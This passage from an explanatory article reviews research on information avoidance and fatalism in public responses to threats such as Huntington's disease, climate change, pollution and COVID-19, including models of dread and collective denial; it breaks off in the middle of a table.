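# Information avoidance and fatalism in public responses to existential threats

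## What information avoidance and fatalism are

Information avoidance and fatalism are two ways people respond to a threat. People who avoid information choose not to learn, or put off learning, something that they know is available and that may be unwelcome. Fatalistic people believe that an outcome will happen whatever they do, or whatever anyone does. Researchers have studied both responses in people facing illness, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and the same questions now arise about how people respond to warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

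Nancy Wexler, an American neuropsychologist, is a well-documented case of information avoidance. Her mother had Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that destroys control of movement, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. Wexler led the fieldwork in Venezuela that helped scientists find a genetic marker for the disease in 1983 and the gene itself ten years later. Those discoveries made a predictive test possible, but she never took it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The researcher who didn’t want to know* (2026), she wrote in her memoir that she "preferred to meet the devil when he was on my doorstep." In 2019, when she needed a diagnosis to join a drug trial, she finally asked a neurologist and learned that she had the disease.

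Mayer Hillman, a social scientist in London, expressed fatalism in *‘We’re doomed’*, Barkham's (2018) interview with him for *The Guardian* when he was 86. Hillman said that nothing could reverse the melting of the polar ice caps and that he would stop writing because there was nothing more to say. He had argued for cycling as the main mode of transport, but because he expected doom, he now called that case "almost irrelevant" (quoted in iBrattleboro's *We’re Doomed, And That May Be Good News*). He also said that people had to stop burning fossil fuels, so he was not entirely fatalistic.

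Wexler declined to learn her own fate but spent decades working against the disease, while Hillman faced the danger and stopped writing. Believing a warning, worrying about it, ranking it as important, and acting on it can therefore occur separately, though people often confuse them. Political scientists use the term "issue salience" for how high people rank a problem among those that matter to them. The poll question "How worried are you about climate change?" measures worry, while "What is the most important problem facing the country?" measures salience. A person can truthfully answer "very worried" to the first and "the cost of living" to the second.

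### Information avoidance

Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review a large body of research in which people turn down free and useful information. They count a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and either has free access to it or would decline it even if it were free. This behavior conflicts with the standard economic account, in which information is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions. In that account, free information can never do harm outside strategic situations, because anyone who finds it useless can ignore it.

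The second condition matters most. A patient who skips an expensive test may dislike the price, the possible result or both, and may cite the price to hide a dislike of the result. Huntington's testing is a fairly clear case of avoidance. CNN (2016) reported that the economist Emily Oster examined the responses of about 1,000 Americans at risk and found that none of them named cost as the problem. They said, "I don't want to know." The condition also excludes people who ignore a subject because they are short of time, since even free information takes time to absorb. Most people who have never read a report on pandemic preparedness are not avoiding it in this sense.

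The simplest way to avoid information is not to ask for it. The review describes an experiment by Eil and Rao in which participants took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks, and then received a first hint of the result. Those who got a disappointing hint were less likely to want the full result, and some paid not to see it.

People can choose not to pay attention to information within their reach. Brock and Balloun played speeches to smokers and nonsmokers through static, which listeners could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech that denied the link between smoking and cancer than to clear one that affirmed it, and nonsmokers did the reverse.

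Other people pay attention to a message but find reasons to dismiss it. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side judged the unwelcome study weaker, and the two sides ended further apart than they began. Finally, some people forget unwelcome information. When Shu and Gino gave participants a chance to cheat for money, those who cheated afterwards remembered fewer items from a moral code they had read, even when they were paid to remember accurately.

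Golman and colleagues define information avoidance broadly. Their definition includes not asking for information and not paying attention to it, which keep information out, as well as interpreting it away and forgetting it, which deal with information that has already arrived. A person who successfully interprets a warning away ends up not believing it, so an observer who meets them afterwards may be unable to tell whether the avoidance or the disbelief came first.

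Wexler's case has some of this mixture. She told Grady (2020), in *Haunted by a Gene*, that she could not have lived with the knowledge, and that because she felt fine, she had assumed she would not get the disease.

A second line of research uses the term deliberate ignorance for the conscious choice not to seek or use information. Other writers call it willful or motivated ignorance, often where the motive is self-serving. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, who brought this work together, classify it by what the ignorance does for the person who chooses it. They distinguish six functions:

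- regulating emotion and avoiding regret, as when a person at risk declines a genetic test
- preserving suspense or surprise, as when parents ask not to be told the sex of an unborn child
- protecting performance, as when an anxious student skips the practice test that might confirm the anxiety
- gaining a strategic advantage, as when a union leader does not poll the members on whether they would accept the employer's first offer, or when an official prefers not to learn something that would create a duty to act
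- preserving impartiality, as when a journal hides authors' names from the reviewers of their papers
- managing a supply of information too large for anyone to take in

Several of these are clearly reasonable, and blind review benefits the public. The sixth would not count as avoidance for Golman and colleagues, because it responds to the effort that attention requires. The first and the fourth matter most when the information concerns a danger, and they harm different people. A person who declines a test to keep their peace of mind bears most of the harm, while an official who would rather not know passes it on to the public.

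Whether emotional avoidance is rational is disputed. The argument against it is that people who shut out evidence will hold less well-founded beliefs. In *Embodied Irrationality?*, Arfini and Magnani (2021) respond by distinguishing willful ignorance from knowledge avoidance. In willful ignorance, people avoid every situation in which they might learn something, even by accident, and lose track of what they are missing. In knowledge avoidance, people choose not to find out one specific fact, knowing which fact it is and how it would make them feel. Arfini and Magnani argue that knowledge avoidance can be rational, because the feelings are a real drawback of knowing and the person remains aware of what they don't know.

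Wexler's decision fits their description of knowledge avoidance well, at least until her symptoms began. The argument is weaker when the information would change what the person can do. Wexler gave up little by waiting because no treatment for Huntington's existed, but someone who refuses to have a treatable lump examined may give up a great deal.

### Fatalism

In everyday use, "fatalism" means resignation towards events that people think are inevitable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. Philosophers usually use the word for the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they do, which they derive from the laws of logic or from God's foreknowledge. Research on public responses to danger concerns the everyday sense.

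The everyday belief that the future will turn out the same way regardless of what people choose hardly makes sense when applied to everything at once. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls it barely coherent. According to an ancient puzzle known as the lazy argument, there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill, because if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call one, and if you are fated not to, the doctor cannot help. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the recovery may be fated to come about through the doctor. The argument wrongly infers "it will happen whatever I do" from "it will happen".

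Fatalism about a single outcome is coherent and sometimes correct. A carrier of the Huntington's gene, for example, currently has no way to avoid the disease. A belief is fatalistic because of its content, and whether it is mistaken depends on the facts about the threat.

A fatalist thinks a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not people act, while a pessimist thinks it is likely in both cases. Someone who thinks action would lower the chance of a disaster from 90 percent to 70 percent is very pessimistic but has an excellent reason to act, whereas someone who puts the chance at 30 percent either way is less pessimistic but has no reason to act. Doomism is fatalism about a shared threat, the belief that it is too late to prevent or limit the catastrophe. The definition includes "limit" because many catastrophes come in degrees, so a person can be right that some harm is now certain but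 wrong that it is too late to prevent any of the rest.

The opposite of fatalism is efficacy, which psychologists divide into parts. Response efficacy is the belief that an action works, self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out, and collective efficacy is the belief that people can succeed together. A person can lack one of these beliefs while holding the others. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but equally sure that they can't quit.

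### Responses that look alike

Suppose a town learns of cracks in the dam upstream and invites its residents to a meeting about repairs. Most stay at home. The organisers see only a mostly empty hall, which could have at least five explanations.

| Response | What the absent resident thinks | What might bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| Information avoidance | "I would rather not hear how bad it is." | News in a form they can bear, joined to something they can do |
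| Fatalism | "The dam will go whatever anyone does." | Evidence that repairs work |
| Disbelief | "The dam is sound." | Evidence of the cracks, from someone they trust |
| Indifference | "It may fail, but it is no concern of mine." | A reason why it concerns them |
| Sound judgement of small influence | "Repairs would work, but one more person at a meeting changes nothing." | A way to make their effort count, such as a binding vote |

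Each response needs a different remedy. Photographs of the cracks are the right thing to show a disbeliever, but a fatalist already accepts that the cracks are there and may take the pictures as confirmation. An avoider stayed at home to escape just that kind of evidence. Fatalism and disbelief are easy to confuse from outside because both lead people to do nothing, but fatalists believe the danger is real and disbelievers don't. The climate "doomers" whom Nexus Media News describes, for example, think that climate change is very real and that scientists, if anything, understate it.

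Fatalism is hardest to distinguish from the sound judgement that one person has little influence. Suppose a treaty would cut the yearly risk of some disaster from 20 percent to 10 percent, and one citizen's letter raises the chance of the treaty by one in a million. The letter then lowers the yearly risk by one in ten million. A citizen who thinks the letter makes almost no difference is right, and can still think that enough letters would bring about the treaty and that the treaty would work. A fatalist about the disaster thinks that even the treaty would not reduce the risk. Both will answer "no" to a survey question such as "Is there anything you can do about this?" Whether a reduction of one in ten million is reason enough to write depends partly on how many people the disaster would harm.

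### How researchers measure these responses

The easiest method is to ask people what they would do, which yields a stated preference. Before a Huntington's test existed, Wexler asked members of affected families whether they would take one, and two-thirds said yes. *The calculus of ignorance*, a review of Hertwig and Engel's book, reports that less than a quarter of people at risk chose the test once it was available. The two figures come from different groups, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. Wexler had warned in her doctoral thesis that many people would change their minds, and she later changed hers. Stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of what people will actually do.

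Observed choice is stronger evidence, but it can leave the motive unclear. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 percent never went back for the result, and only 23 percent of these said that fear had kept them away. The rate of avoidance among those tested is therefore 18 percent if every uncollected result counts, or about 4 percent if only admitted fear does. The true figure may lie between the two, since some people who were afraid will have given another reason. Experimenters can narrow this range by requiring people to give something up to remain uninformed, so that only those who actively want to avoid the information will do so.

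Researchers usually measure fatalism with an attitude scale. They ask respondents how strongly they agree with statements such as "If it is going to happen, it will happen whatever I do", and average the answers into a score. A scale can pick up differences of degree that a yes-or-no question misses, but it does not record the reasons for the belief. A patient who cannot afford treatment and a patient who wrongly thinks it useless may therefore get the same score.

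Studies that use scales often report a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which shows how closely two measures move together. It runs from −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). By a common convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. If two measures are unrelated, 50 percent of the people who score in the upper half on one also score in the upper half on the other. For bell-shaped scores, that share is about 53 percent when *r* is 0.1, 60 percent when it is 0.3 and 67 percent when it is 0.5, so even a "large" correlation leaves a third of them in the lower half on the other measure. Some studies report *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. With groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1.

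A correlation between fatalism and inaction on climate change would not show which causes the other. Fatalism may stop people from acting, or people who don't want to act may find fatalism convenient. A young person quoted in The New York Times (2022) took the second view, that "it's too late" means "the responsibility is off me."

Experiments more often report an effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Ganguly and Tasoff, whose study Golman and colleagues also review, offered participants tests for two herpes viruses. To avoid learning the result, 5 percent gave up $10 for the type 1 virus and 16 percent did so for type 2, which most of them thought more serious. The difference is 11 percentage points. Avoidance also more than tripled, which sounds far more dramatic, but a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent would be a tripling too. In an experiment that shows a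 message to 500 people and withholds it from another 500, a difference of up to about six points can arise by chance alone when opinion is evenly split.

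## Why people decline useful information

Some people gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes. Standard decision theory rules out paying to avoid information, because people can simply ignore it.

Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of an illness. Treatment is worth 10 units of well-being to someone who is ill, but its side effects cost anyone who takes it 3 units. Taking the treatment without a test brings 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 on average, so an untested patient should leave it alone and get 0. A patient who takes a free test can have the treatment only if ill, which brings 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 1.4 on average. The test is therefore worth 1.4 units. Economists write the value of information as

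E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where *a* is the action, *s* the state of the world, *u* the resulting well-being and E the average over states. The difference can never be negative. Someone who learns the state first can pick the best action for each state, and the action they would have picked blind is always among the options.

### Adding dread to the calculation

The theory leaves out how the patient feels in the meantime. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended it to cover anticipatory feelings, the pleasure or dread people feel now about what they expect later. Botond Kőszegi applied the idea in 2003 to patients who put off seeing a doctor.

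Suppose a patient who assigns probability *b* to having the illness feels dread of −10*b*². Before the test, the patient puts the probability at 0.2 and feels −10 × 0.04 = −0.4. The test has a 20 percent chance of making the patient certain of the illness, which feels like −10, and an 80 percent chance of bringing complete relief, for an average of −2. The test therefore adds 1.6 units of expected dread. If acting on bad news gains *G*, the test's expected practical benefit is 0.2*G*, and the patient takes it only if 0.2*G* is more than 1.6, or *G* is more than 8. In the example above *G* was 10 − 3 = 7, so the patient declines a free and useful test without having miscalculated.

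The result depends on how dread grows with belief. Before a test, the patient's belief must equal the average of the beliefs that the test may produce, here 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If dread is proportional to belief, the test leaves average dread unchanged, and the patient would take it for any *G* above zero. The patient would avoid the test only if dread grows faster than belief. If dread grows as the square of belief, for example, it rises twenty-five-fold when belief rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1. If dread grows more slowly than belief, so that a small chance already feels terrible, the patient should want to know even when nothing can be done.

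| Dread at belief *b* | Without the test | With the test, on average | Emotional effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10*b*² | −0.4 | −2 | costs 1.6 |
| −10*b* | −2 | −2 | none |
| −10√*b* | −4.5 | −2 | gains 2.5 |

If doctors give the treatment only after a positive test, the patient in the first row looks when *G* exceeds 10(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of illness. The threshold is 8 when the chance is 20 percent and 5 when it is 50 percent. People who think they are probably safe have the most peace of mind to lose, so the treatment must be better to make looking worthwhile for them. Doubling the dread of certain illness, from 10 to 20, doubles the threshold. For a catastrophe that threatens everyone, *G* is close to zero for most people, because one person can do little about it. The model therefore predicts that some people who are not fatalists, and who believe that a joint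 effort would succeed, will still avoid the news.

But feelings depend on attention as well as beliefs. Golman and colleagues cite research by Sicherman and others on investors, who tended to log in to their accounts repeatedly on weekends when the market had risen. The market was closed, so they could learn nothing new from a second look, but they seem to have enjoyed looking. Similarly, someone may avoid an article about a danger they already fully accept because reading it would make them think about the danger, and a model based only on beliefs cannot explain that.

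### Beliefs that protect themselves

In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's account of "optimal expectations", people adopt the beliefs that best balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the bad decisions it leads to. A patient who has settled on "I don't have it" feels no dread. Taking a test would now add 2 units of expected dread instead of 1.6, so *G* has to exceed 10. Curvature no longer matters either, since the optimist loses 2 units even if dread is proportional to belief.

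Emily Oster and her colleagues applied this idea to Huntington's disease. The idea fits Nancy Wexler's remark that she felt fine and so had assumed she would not get the disease. But to know that their optimism is worth protecting, people must at some level keep track of the true odds, and it is not obvious how they can do that while sincerely believing something else.

What a doctor or government should do depends on which version is right. Repeating the odds will not persuade people to come in if they already know them and dread certainty. Correcting the odds might help people who have convinced themselves they are safe, though they are also the most likely to forget the correction.

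### How many people avoid medical information

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that he not be told about one gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) opens with his case. It pools 92 studies and 6 datasets from an American national health survey, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30 percent avoided medical information or said they were likely to.

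| Disease | Share avoiding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

The dread model predicts this order. Patients can manage diabetes for decades, treatment prolongs life with HIV and many cancers, and nobody can yet cure Huntington's or Alzheimer's. But the intervals, which show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, overlap so much that the order could be partly due to chance. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with 251 participants in total. The diseases also differ in who gets them, how shameful people find them and what a test involves.

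The 30 percent figure also combines people who refused a test, people who never came back for a result, people who stayed away from doctors and people who only said they would rather not know. The 40 percent figure for Huntington's is far below the share of people at risk who have gone untested, probably in part because some studies counted intentions. The total of half a million participants is also less impressive than it sounds, because a single American study of HIV testing supplied 366,280 of them.

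Offer and colleagues also looked at which people avoid information.

| Characteristic | Correlation with avoidance | Studies or datasets | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stigma | 0.36 | 3 | 1,782 |
| Self-efficacy | −0.28 | 12 | 28,099 |
| Information overload | 0.26 | 12 | 26,573 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 | 13 | 26,978 |
| Fatalism | 0.20 | 12 | 28,221 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | 19 | 31,784 |
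| Perceived threat | 0.00 | 19 | 32,510 |

Stigma had the largest correlation with avoidance but the least evidence behind it. Education, income and employment were each weakly associated with less avoidance, while gender and race showed no association. The link with fatalism matters most here because this report is about both responses, but it is modest. About 56 percent of the more fatalistic half of people would also be in the more avoidant half, compared with 50 percent by chance, so most avoidance comes from something other than fatalism.

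The average of zero for perceived threat is more surprising, because one might expect frightened people to avoid information most. The individual results ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, so people who felt more threatened avoided information less in some groups and more in others. The dread model could explain this. The more likely people think an illness is, the less peace of mind they have to lose by checking, but the more terrible they think it is, the more they have to lose. Questionnaires about "threat" often measure both. This explanation is after the fact, though, and no one designed these studies to test it.

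In 87 percent of these studies, researchers recorded what people did or said without changing anything, so fatalism may not cause the avoidance. People who skip tests may stay fatalistic because they never hear about the treatments, or living far from a decent clinic may produce both. Only 18 percent of the studies reported random sampling, and only 3 percent were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. Offer and colleagues also planned to pool the effects of avoidance on well-being and mortality but found too little data, so the overall harm from medical avoidance is still unknown.

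### An experiment on air pollution

To find out whether people look more when they believe they can act, researchers have to change that belief. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control*, did this with 2,031 people in India. In their model a person's well-being is

*U* = −(1 − *γa*)*Z* − *a*²*C*

where *Z* is the harm from pollution, *a* how much the person does to protect themselves, *C* the cost of protection, and *γ* how well the person believes protection works, from 0 to 1. People feel dread according to the harm they currently believe in and suffer the true harm later. Take a harm of 10 that has a 20 percent chance of occurring, so that the average is 2, and a cost of 10. If people think protection is useless (*γ* = 0), everyone who believes in a harm below 2 prefers not to know. If they think it works fully (*γ* = 1), the cut-off falls to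 about 1.1, and the moderate optimists in between now want the information. Pessimists want it in either case, since for them the truth is likely to come as a relief.

All participants first read about the causes and dangers of air pollution, including an estimate of 1.7 million premature deaths a year in India. A randomly chosen group then read a list of ways to protect oneself, such as masks, air purifiers and clean cooking fuel. Next, everyone chose whether to see how many years of life pollution takes from the average resident of their district. The computer followed each choice only 60 percent of the time, so some people who had declined saw the number anyway. After two minutes of counting coins, those who had seen the number tried to recall it, for a reward of 40 rupees if exactly right and 20 if within half a year.

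Reading the list made people feel somewhat more in control, by 0.19 standard deviations, but no more willing to look at the number. Among those who read it, 8.2 percent declined to see the number, compared with 7.9 percent of those who did not. The researchers had predicted in their plan, *Perceived Control and Motivated Cognition about Air Pollution* (2022), that the list would make people more willing to look. It did reduce the share of people who could not recall the number, from 26.5 percent to 19.8 percent.

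Balietti and colleagues interpret the failures of memory as partly deliberate, and some of their results support this. Among participants who had not read the list, those who saw the number against their wishes were about 20 points less likely to remember it than those who had wanted to see it. Only 45 percent of those who had rated their local air as excellent remembered the number, although the air in their districts was about as bad as where people had middling views. The list raised recall in this optimistic group by about 14 points and cut refusals by 6 points, which fits the model. However, the group made up less than a fifth of the sample, and these two results come from comparing five groups on two outcomes, so chance could account for one of them. The overall gain in memory may also have a simpler explanation. The people who got the list had to summarise it and answer a question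 about it, while the others had no extra task, and this work may have made them take the whole subject more seriously.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,264 people in the United States, where pollution shortens the average participant's life by about half a year instead of six. The list raised the sense of control much more, by about half a standard deviation. It changed neither refusals (16.5 percent without it, 17.7 percent with it) nor recall in the sample as a whole, though recall again improved among optimists. The American result also rules out one explanation for the failed prediction, that too few people declined for the list to reduce refusals much. That was possible in India, but twice as many people declined in the United States.

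The final version appeared in *The Economic Journal* as *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action* (2026), and its abstract emphasizes recall. *The Comfort of Not Knowing*, a University of Zurich article on the study from the department of one of its authors, advises governments to pair bad news with concrete ways of coping. That seems sensible for people who are already listening, but the experiment gives much less reason to think that it brings in people who would rather not listen. The remedies were also private. A mask protects its wearer whatever anyone else does, which is not true of most things a citizen can do about a climate disaster or a war.

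### Avoidance during COVID-19

The pandemic produced enough research on information avoidance for Li to publish a meta-analysis in 2023. Several of the surveys fit poorly with the idea that people avoid information out of fear. *Double burden of COVID-19 knowledge deficit* found that the people who avoided information most worried less about the disease and thought they were less likely to catch it. They may have been indifferent, or they may have been calm because they had avoided the news, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. People with low health literacy, who find medical information hard to understand and use, also avoided it more.

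*What Drives Elderly People in China Away from COVID-19 Information?* reports the reasons 907 older residents of Wuhan gave for avoiding information about the disease. Respondents could give several reasons. Being overwhelmed by the amount of information was chosen by 67.5 percent, while 58.1 percent thought the disease was already well under control in China, 56.4 percent thought most of the information was useless to them, and 45.4 percent cited fear, anxiety or sadness. Some people would rather admit to being busy than to being frightened, but much of this avoidance still looks like a reaction to the volume and uselessness of the information.

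*The Public's Risk Information Seeking and Avoidance in China*, which covers the early COVID-19 outbreak, reports that people who felt able to find the information they needed avoided information less, as did those who thought others expected them to keep informed. All the factors in the analysis together explained 26 percent of the variation in avoidance.

### News avoidance and overload

Far more people avoid the news than avoided the number in the pollution experiment. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan, lead author on the institute's yearly survey of news audiences, said that 42 percent of people sometimes or often avoid the news, about the same as the year before but well above 29 percent in 2017. The figure rose markedly in Denmark and Norway in 2026. The institute's director, Mitali Mukherjee, described news avoidance as an attitude as much as a behavior, so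 a person who "sometimes" avoids the news may still read it every day.

Following little news is different from avoiding it. According to the Reuters Institute, 64 percent of people aged 18 to 24 followed the news daily in 2025, compared with 87 percent of those over 55. But 42 percent of the younger group said they sometimes or often avoided the news, close to the 40 percent for all ages. Many young people evidently see little news without trying to avoid it.

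People gave different reasons for avoiding news in 2025. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) lists a bad effect on mood (39 percent), exhaustion from the amount of news (31 percent), too much coverage of war (30 percent) and too much politics (29 percent). If these are shares of the avoiders, roughly one person in six worldwide avoids news because of its effect on their mood. This group is closest to the dread model. People worn out by the amount of news may not be avoiding information at all in Golman and colleagues' sense. A shorter bulletin might win them back, but it would do little for someone who finds one headline about a war unbearable.

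### Not wanting the responsibility

People avoid information to protect their peace of mind about their own future, but they also avoid learning how their choices affect others. *Willful ignorance* (Dana and van der Weele, 2026) reviews this behavior from the standpoint of economics, where it is also puzzling, because a person who cares about others should want to know how to help them, and a person who doesn't care has no reason to avoid finding out.

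The usual experiment is a game in which one player chooses between receiving $6 and $5. In the open version, taking $6 leaves an anonymous partner with $1, while taking $5 gives the partner $5 as well. In the hidden version, the partner's payments may be swapped, so that taking $6 also gives the partner more, and the player can click a button to find out at no cost. Linh Vu and Margarita Leib pooled 22 studies of this kind, with more than 6,000 participants, and described the results in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. When players knew the consequences, 55 percent chose the generous option. When they had to click to find out, 40 percent did not click, and only 39 percent made the choice that helped the partner.

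The fall from 55 to 39 percent matters most because players who did not care about their partner would have taken the $6 in both versions, so they cannot account for it. Some people seem to be generous when the facts leave them no excuse, but prefer to have one. Vu and Leib also found that players who clicked to see the information chose generously more often, by seven percentage points, than players who received it unasked. They take this as evidence that ignorance is partly a way to escape one's own judgement. This is weaker evidence than the fall, since indifferent players have little reason to click, and their absence alone would make the clickers look generous. Laziness may explain some of the rest, as Vu and Leib partly concede.

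*Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2013) varied the payoffs in a similar game. More people chose not to know when the generous choice cost them more, but the amount the other person stood to gain made little difference, as one would expect if people were trying to escape an expensive duty.

People also avoid information about their own effect on the climate. In *On strategic ignorance of environmental harm and social norms* (2014), 53 percent of participants ignored the carbon footprint of a flight before deciding whether to pay to offset it, and those who ignored it were less likely to pay. When the information also included the share of travellers who buy offsets, only 29 percent ignored it. Curiosity about other people may have outweighed the wish for an excuse not to pay.

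### Regret and emotional load

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero proposed that people decline information because they expect to regret asking for it. They named this explanation after Cassandra, who in Greek myth could foresee disasters, including her own death, but could not stop them. The explanation applies to good news too. Parents who ask for the sex of an unborn child may regret spoiling the surprise, though they do not dread the answer. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also predict that people prone to regret should be less willing to find out as the event approaches.

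In a 2026 review, as described in Tel Aviv University's *TAU study*, Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg emphasize that people in effect ask themselves whether they can bear the uncertainty and whether they can bear the truth. Someone who can bear the uncertainty better than the truth leaves a medical result until after a holiday. Someone who cannot bear the uncertainty seeks out painful news even when it is useless. After the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel, many families pressed to learn what had happened to their relatives, although they knew the answer might be devastating. Shoppers do the same on a small scale when they check the price of something they have already bought.

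This account has the advantage of explaining both seeking and avoiding, which a theory of avoidance alone does not. The dread model can also explain both, through the curve in the third row of the earlier table, but it doesn't explain why one person has that curve and another does not. Shani and Zeelenberg's answer is that people look when the uncertainty is harder to bear than the truth. This risks being circular, because whether a person looked can be taken as the evidence of which was harder to bear. Researchers can test the account only if they measure what people can bear before those people choose whether to look.

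### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation accounts for some cases that the others do not. Avoiding a Huntington's test mainly protects the person at risk, so the wish to exploit a partner is not a plausible motive. Dread does not explain why a player declines to click in the $6 game, since the player has no bad news to fear. All of the explanations may apply at once to a warning of a shared catastrophe, because the news is terrible, it implies that people ought to give something up, and there is a great deal of it.

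Telling people that an action works would be the best way to distinguish two of the explanations, because they imply opposite effects. If people avoid information out of dread, the message should make them more willing to look, since the information has become more useful. If they are avoiding responsibility, it could make them less willing, since an effective action is harder to refuse with a clear conscience. The pollution experiment could not show the second effect because its remedies protected the people who used them. A better experiment would randomly vary how well an action works and whether it protects the person taking it or requires them to sacrifice something for others, then measure how many people choose to look.

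To test for regret, researchers could compare people who must decide whether to open a result with people who will receive it regardless. Both groups should feel equal dread, but only those who decide can blame themselves for knowing. Overload is easier to test. Researchers could offer the same bad news in one page or in forty, and if people refuse both versions equally often, overload does not explain the refusals.

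Such experiments would need to record real refusals, because people are bad at predicting when they will refuse information. Deng, Nolte and Loeckenhoff (2020), in *Age Differences in the Consumption and Avoidance of COVID-19 Information*, asked 500 adults about their motives and gave them a chance to opt out of receiving valid information about COVID-19. Because the same people provided both measures, researchers can check whether those who say they are overwhelmed, frightened or uninterested are the ones who decline the information.

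## How avoidance spreads in groups and governments

How much people dread a shared danger depends partly on what they expect others to do about it. Residents below a cracked dam have more to fear from an engineer's report if they expect their neighbours to ignore it than if they expect them to pay for repairs. One person's refusal to face the danger can therefore make the truth more painful for everyone else. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) builds an economic theory of collective denial on this effect. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in 1972 with a study of disastrous government decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

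### Two mayors and a dam

The following illustration adds a second person to the earlier calculation in which a patient weighs dread against the benefit of treatment. It is not Bénabou's own model.

Two mayors govern towns below the same dam, which has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. Each can read a free report that establishes whether the dam is safe. A mayor who learns that it is unsafe takes precautions, for a practical gain of *G*. Dread is again −*Db*², where *b* is the mayor's belief that the dam is unsafe and *D* is how terrible it would be to know this for certain. A mayor reads the report only if *G* is more than 0.8*D*, the same rule that gave the patient a threshold of 8 when *D* was 10.

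Precautions in one town also protect the other. Suppose *D* is 5 if the other mayor would act on bad news and 10 if the other mayor ignores the danger. A mayor who expects the other to act will read the report if *G* is above 4. A mayor who expects the other to ignore the danger will read it only if *G* is above 8. If *G* is 6, the expected well-being of each mayor is as follows.

| | Other mayor reads | Other mayor ignores |
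|---|---|---|
| This mayor reads | 0.2 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.8 |
| This mayor ignores | −5 × 0.2² = −0.2 | −10 × 0.2² = −0.4 |

Each mayor does best by doing what the other does, so both reading and both ignoring are stable outcomes. The mayors get 0.2 each if both read and −0.4 each if both ignore, but a mayor who reads alone gets −0.8. The table leaves out the flood damage that the other town's inaction would later cause, so the outcome when both ignore is worse than −0.4.

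Ignorance spreads here only because *D* depends on whether the other mayor reads the report. If *D* were 5 in either case, both mayors would read it whatever the other did. Huntington's disease is like this, because a stranger's refusal to take the test does not change the prospects of anyone else at risk. If the other mayor's ignorance reduced the danger, so that *D* fell from 10 to 5, each mayor would read the report only if the other did not, so only one of them would end up reading it.

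If *G* is above 8, both mayors read the report whatever they expect of each other, and if it is below 4, neither does. Ordinary citizens, whose *G* is close to zero, would ignore the report even if everyone else read it. Other people's ignorance changes the decision only for those whose own actions do a fair amount of good, such as mayors and managers.

### Bénabou's model of collective denial

In Bénabou's main model, people cannot avoid the news, but they can explain it away. The members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same good or bad news about it. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop, or deny it, keep hoping and carry on. Each ends up with

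*θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*ē*]

where *e* is 1 for a person who carries on and 0 for one who stops, *ē* is the average of the others' choices, and *α* is how far the result depends on the person's own choice. The value of carrying on is *θ*, which equals *θ*ᴴ after good news and *θ*ᴸ after bad news. Carrying on also costs some effort, and people enjoy looking forward to a good result, to a degree that Bénabou writes as *s*.

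If *θ*ᴸ is negative, people who deny bad news and carry on make everyone's prospects worse. This makes the news harder to accept, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If *θ*ᴸ is positive, people with false hope work harder, which benefits everyone. The news then becomes easier to accept, which limits further denial. Bénabou gives team sports and political mobilization as examples of activities in which one person's optimism helps the rest even when it is unjustified.

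Nobody in this model copies the others out of politeness or fear. Nobody learns anything by watching them either, since all have received the same news. Universal acceptance and universal denial can still both be stable, provided that

(1 − *p*)(*θ*ᴴ − *θ*ᴸ) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*ᴸ)

where *p* is the chance of good news. The right-hand side is the harm that the others' denial does to each member, which has to outweigh the appeal that wishful thinking has whatever the others do.

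Suppose carrying on is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news, and good news has a chance of 80 percent. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If 80 percent of each person's result depends on the others, the right-hand side is 0.8 and the condition holds. If only 20 percent does, the right-hand side is 0.2 and it fails. With an effort cost of 0.1, no discounting of the future and no cost of self-deception, the model gives these outcomes:

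| Taste for hope, *s* | 20% of the result depends on others | 80% of the result depends on others |
|---|---|---|
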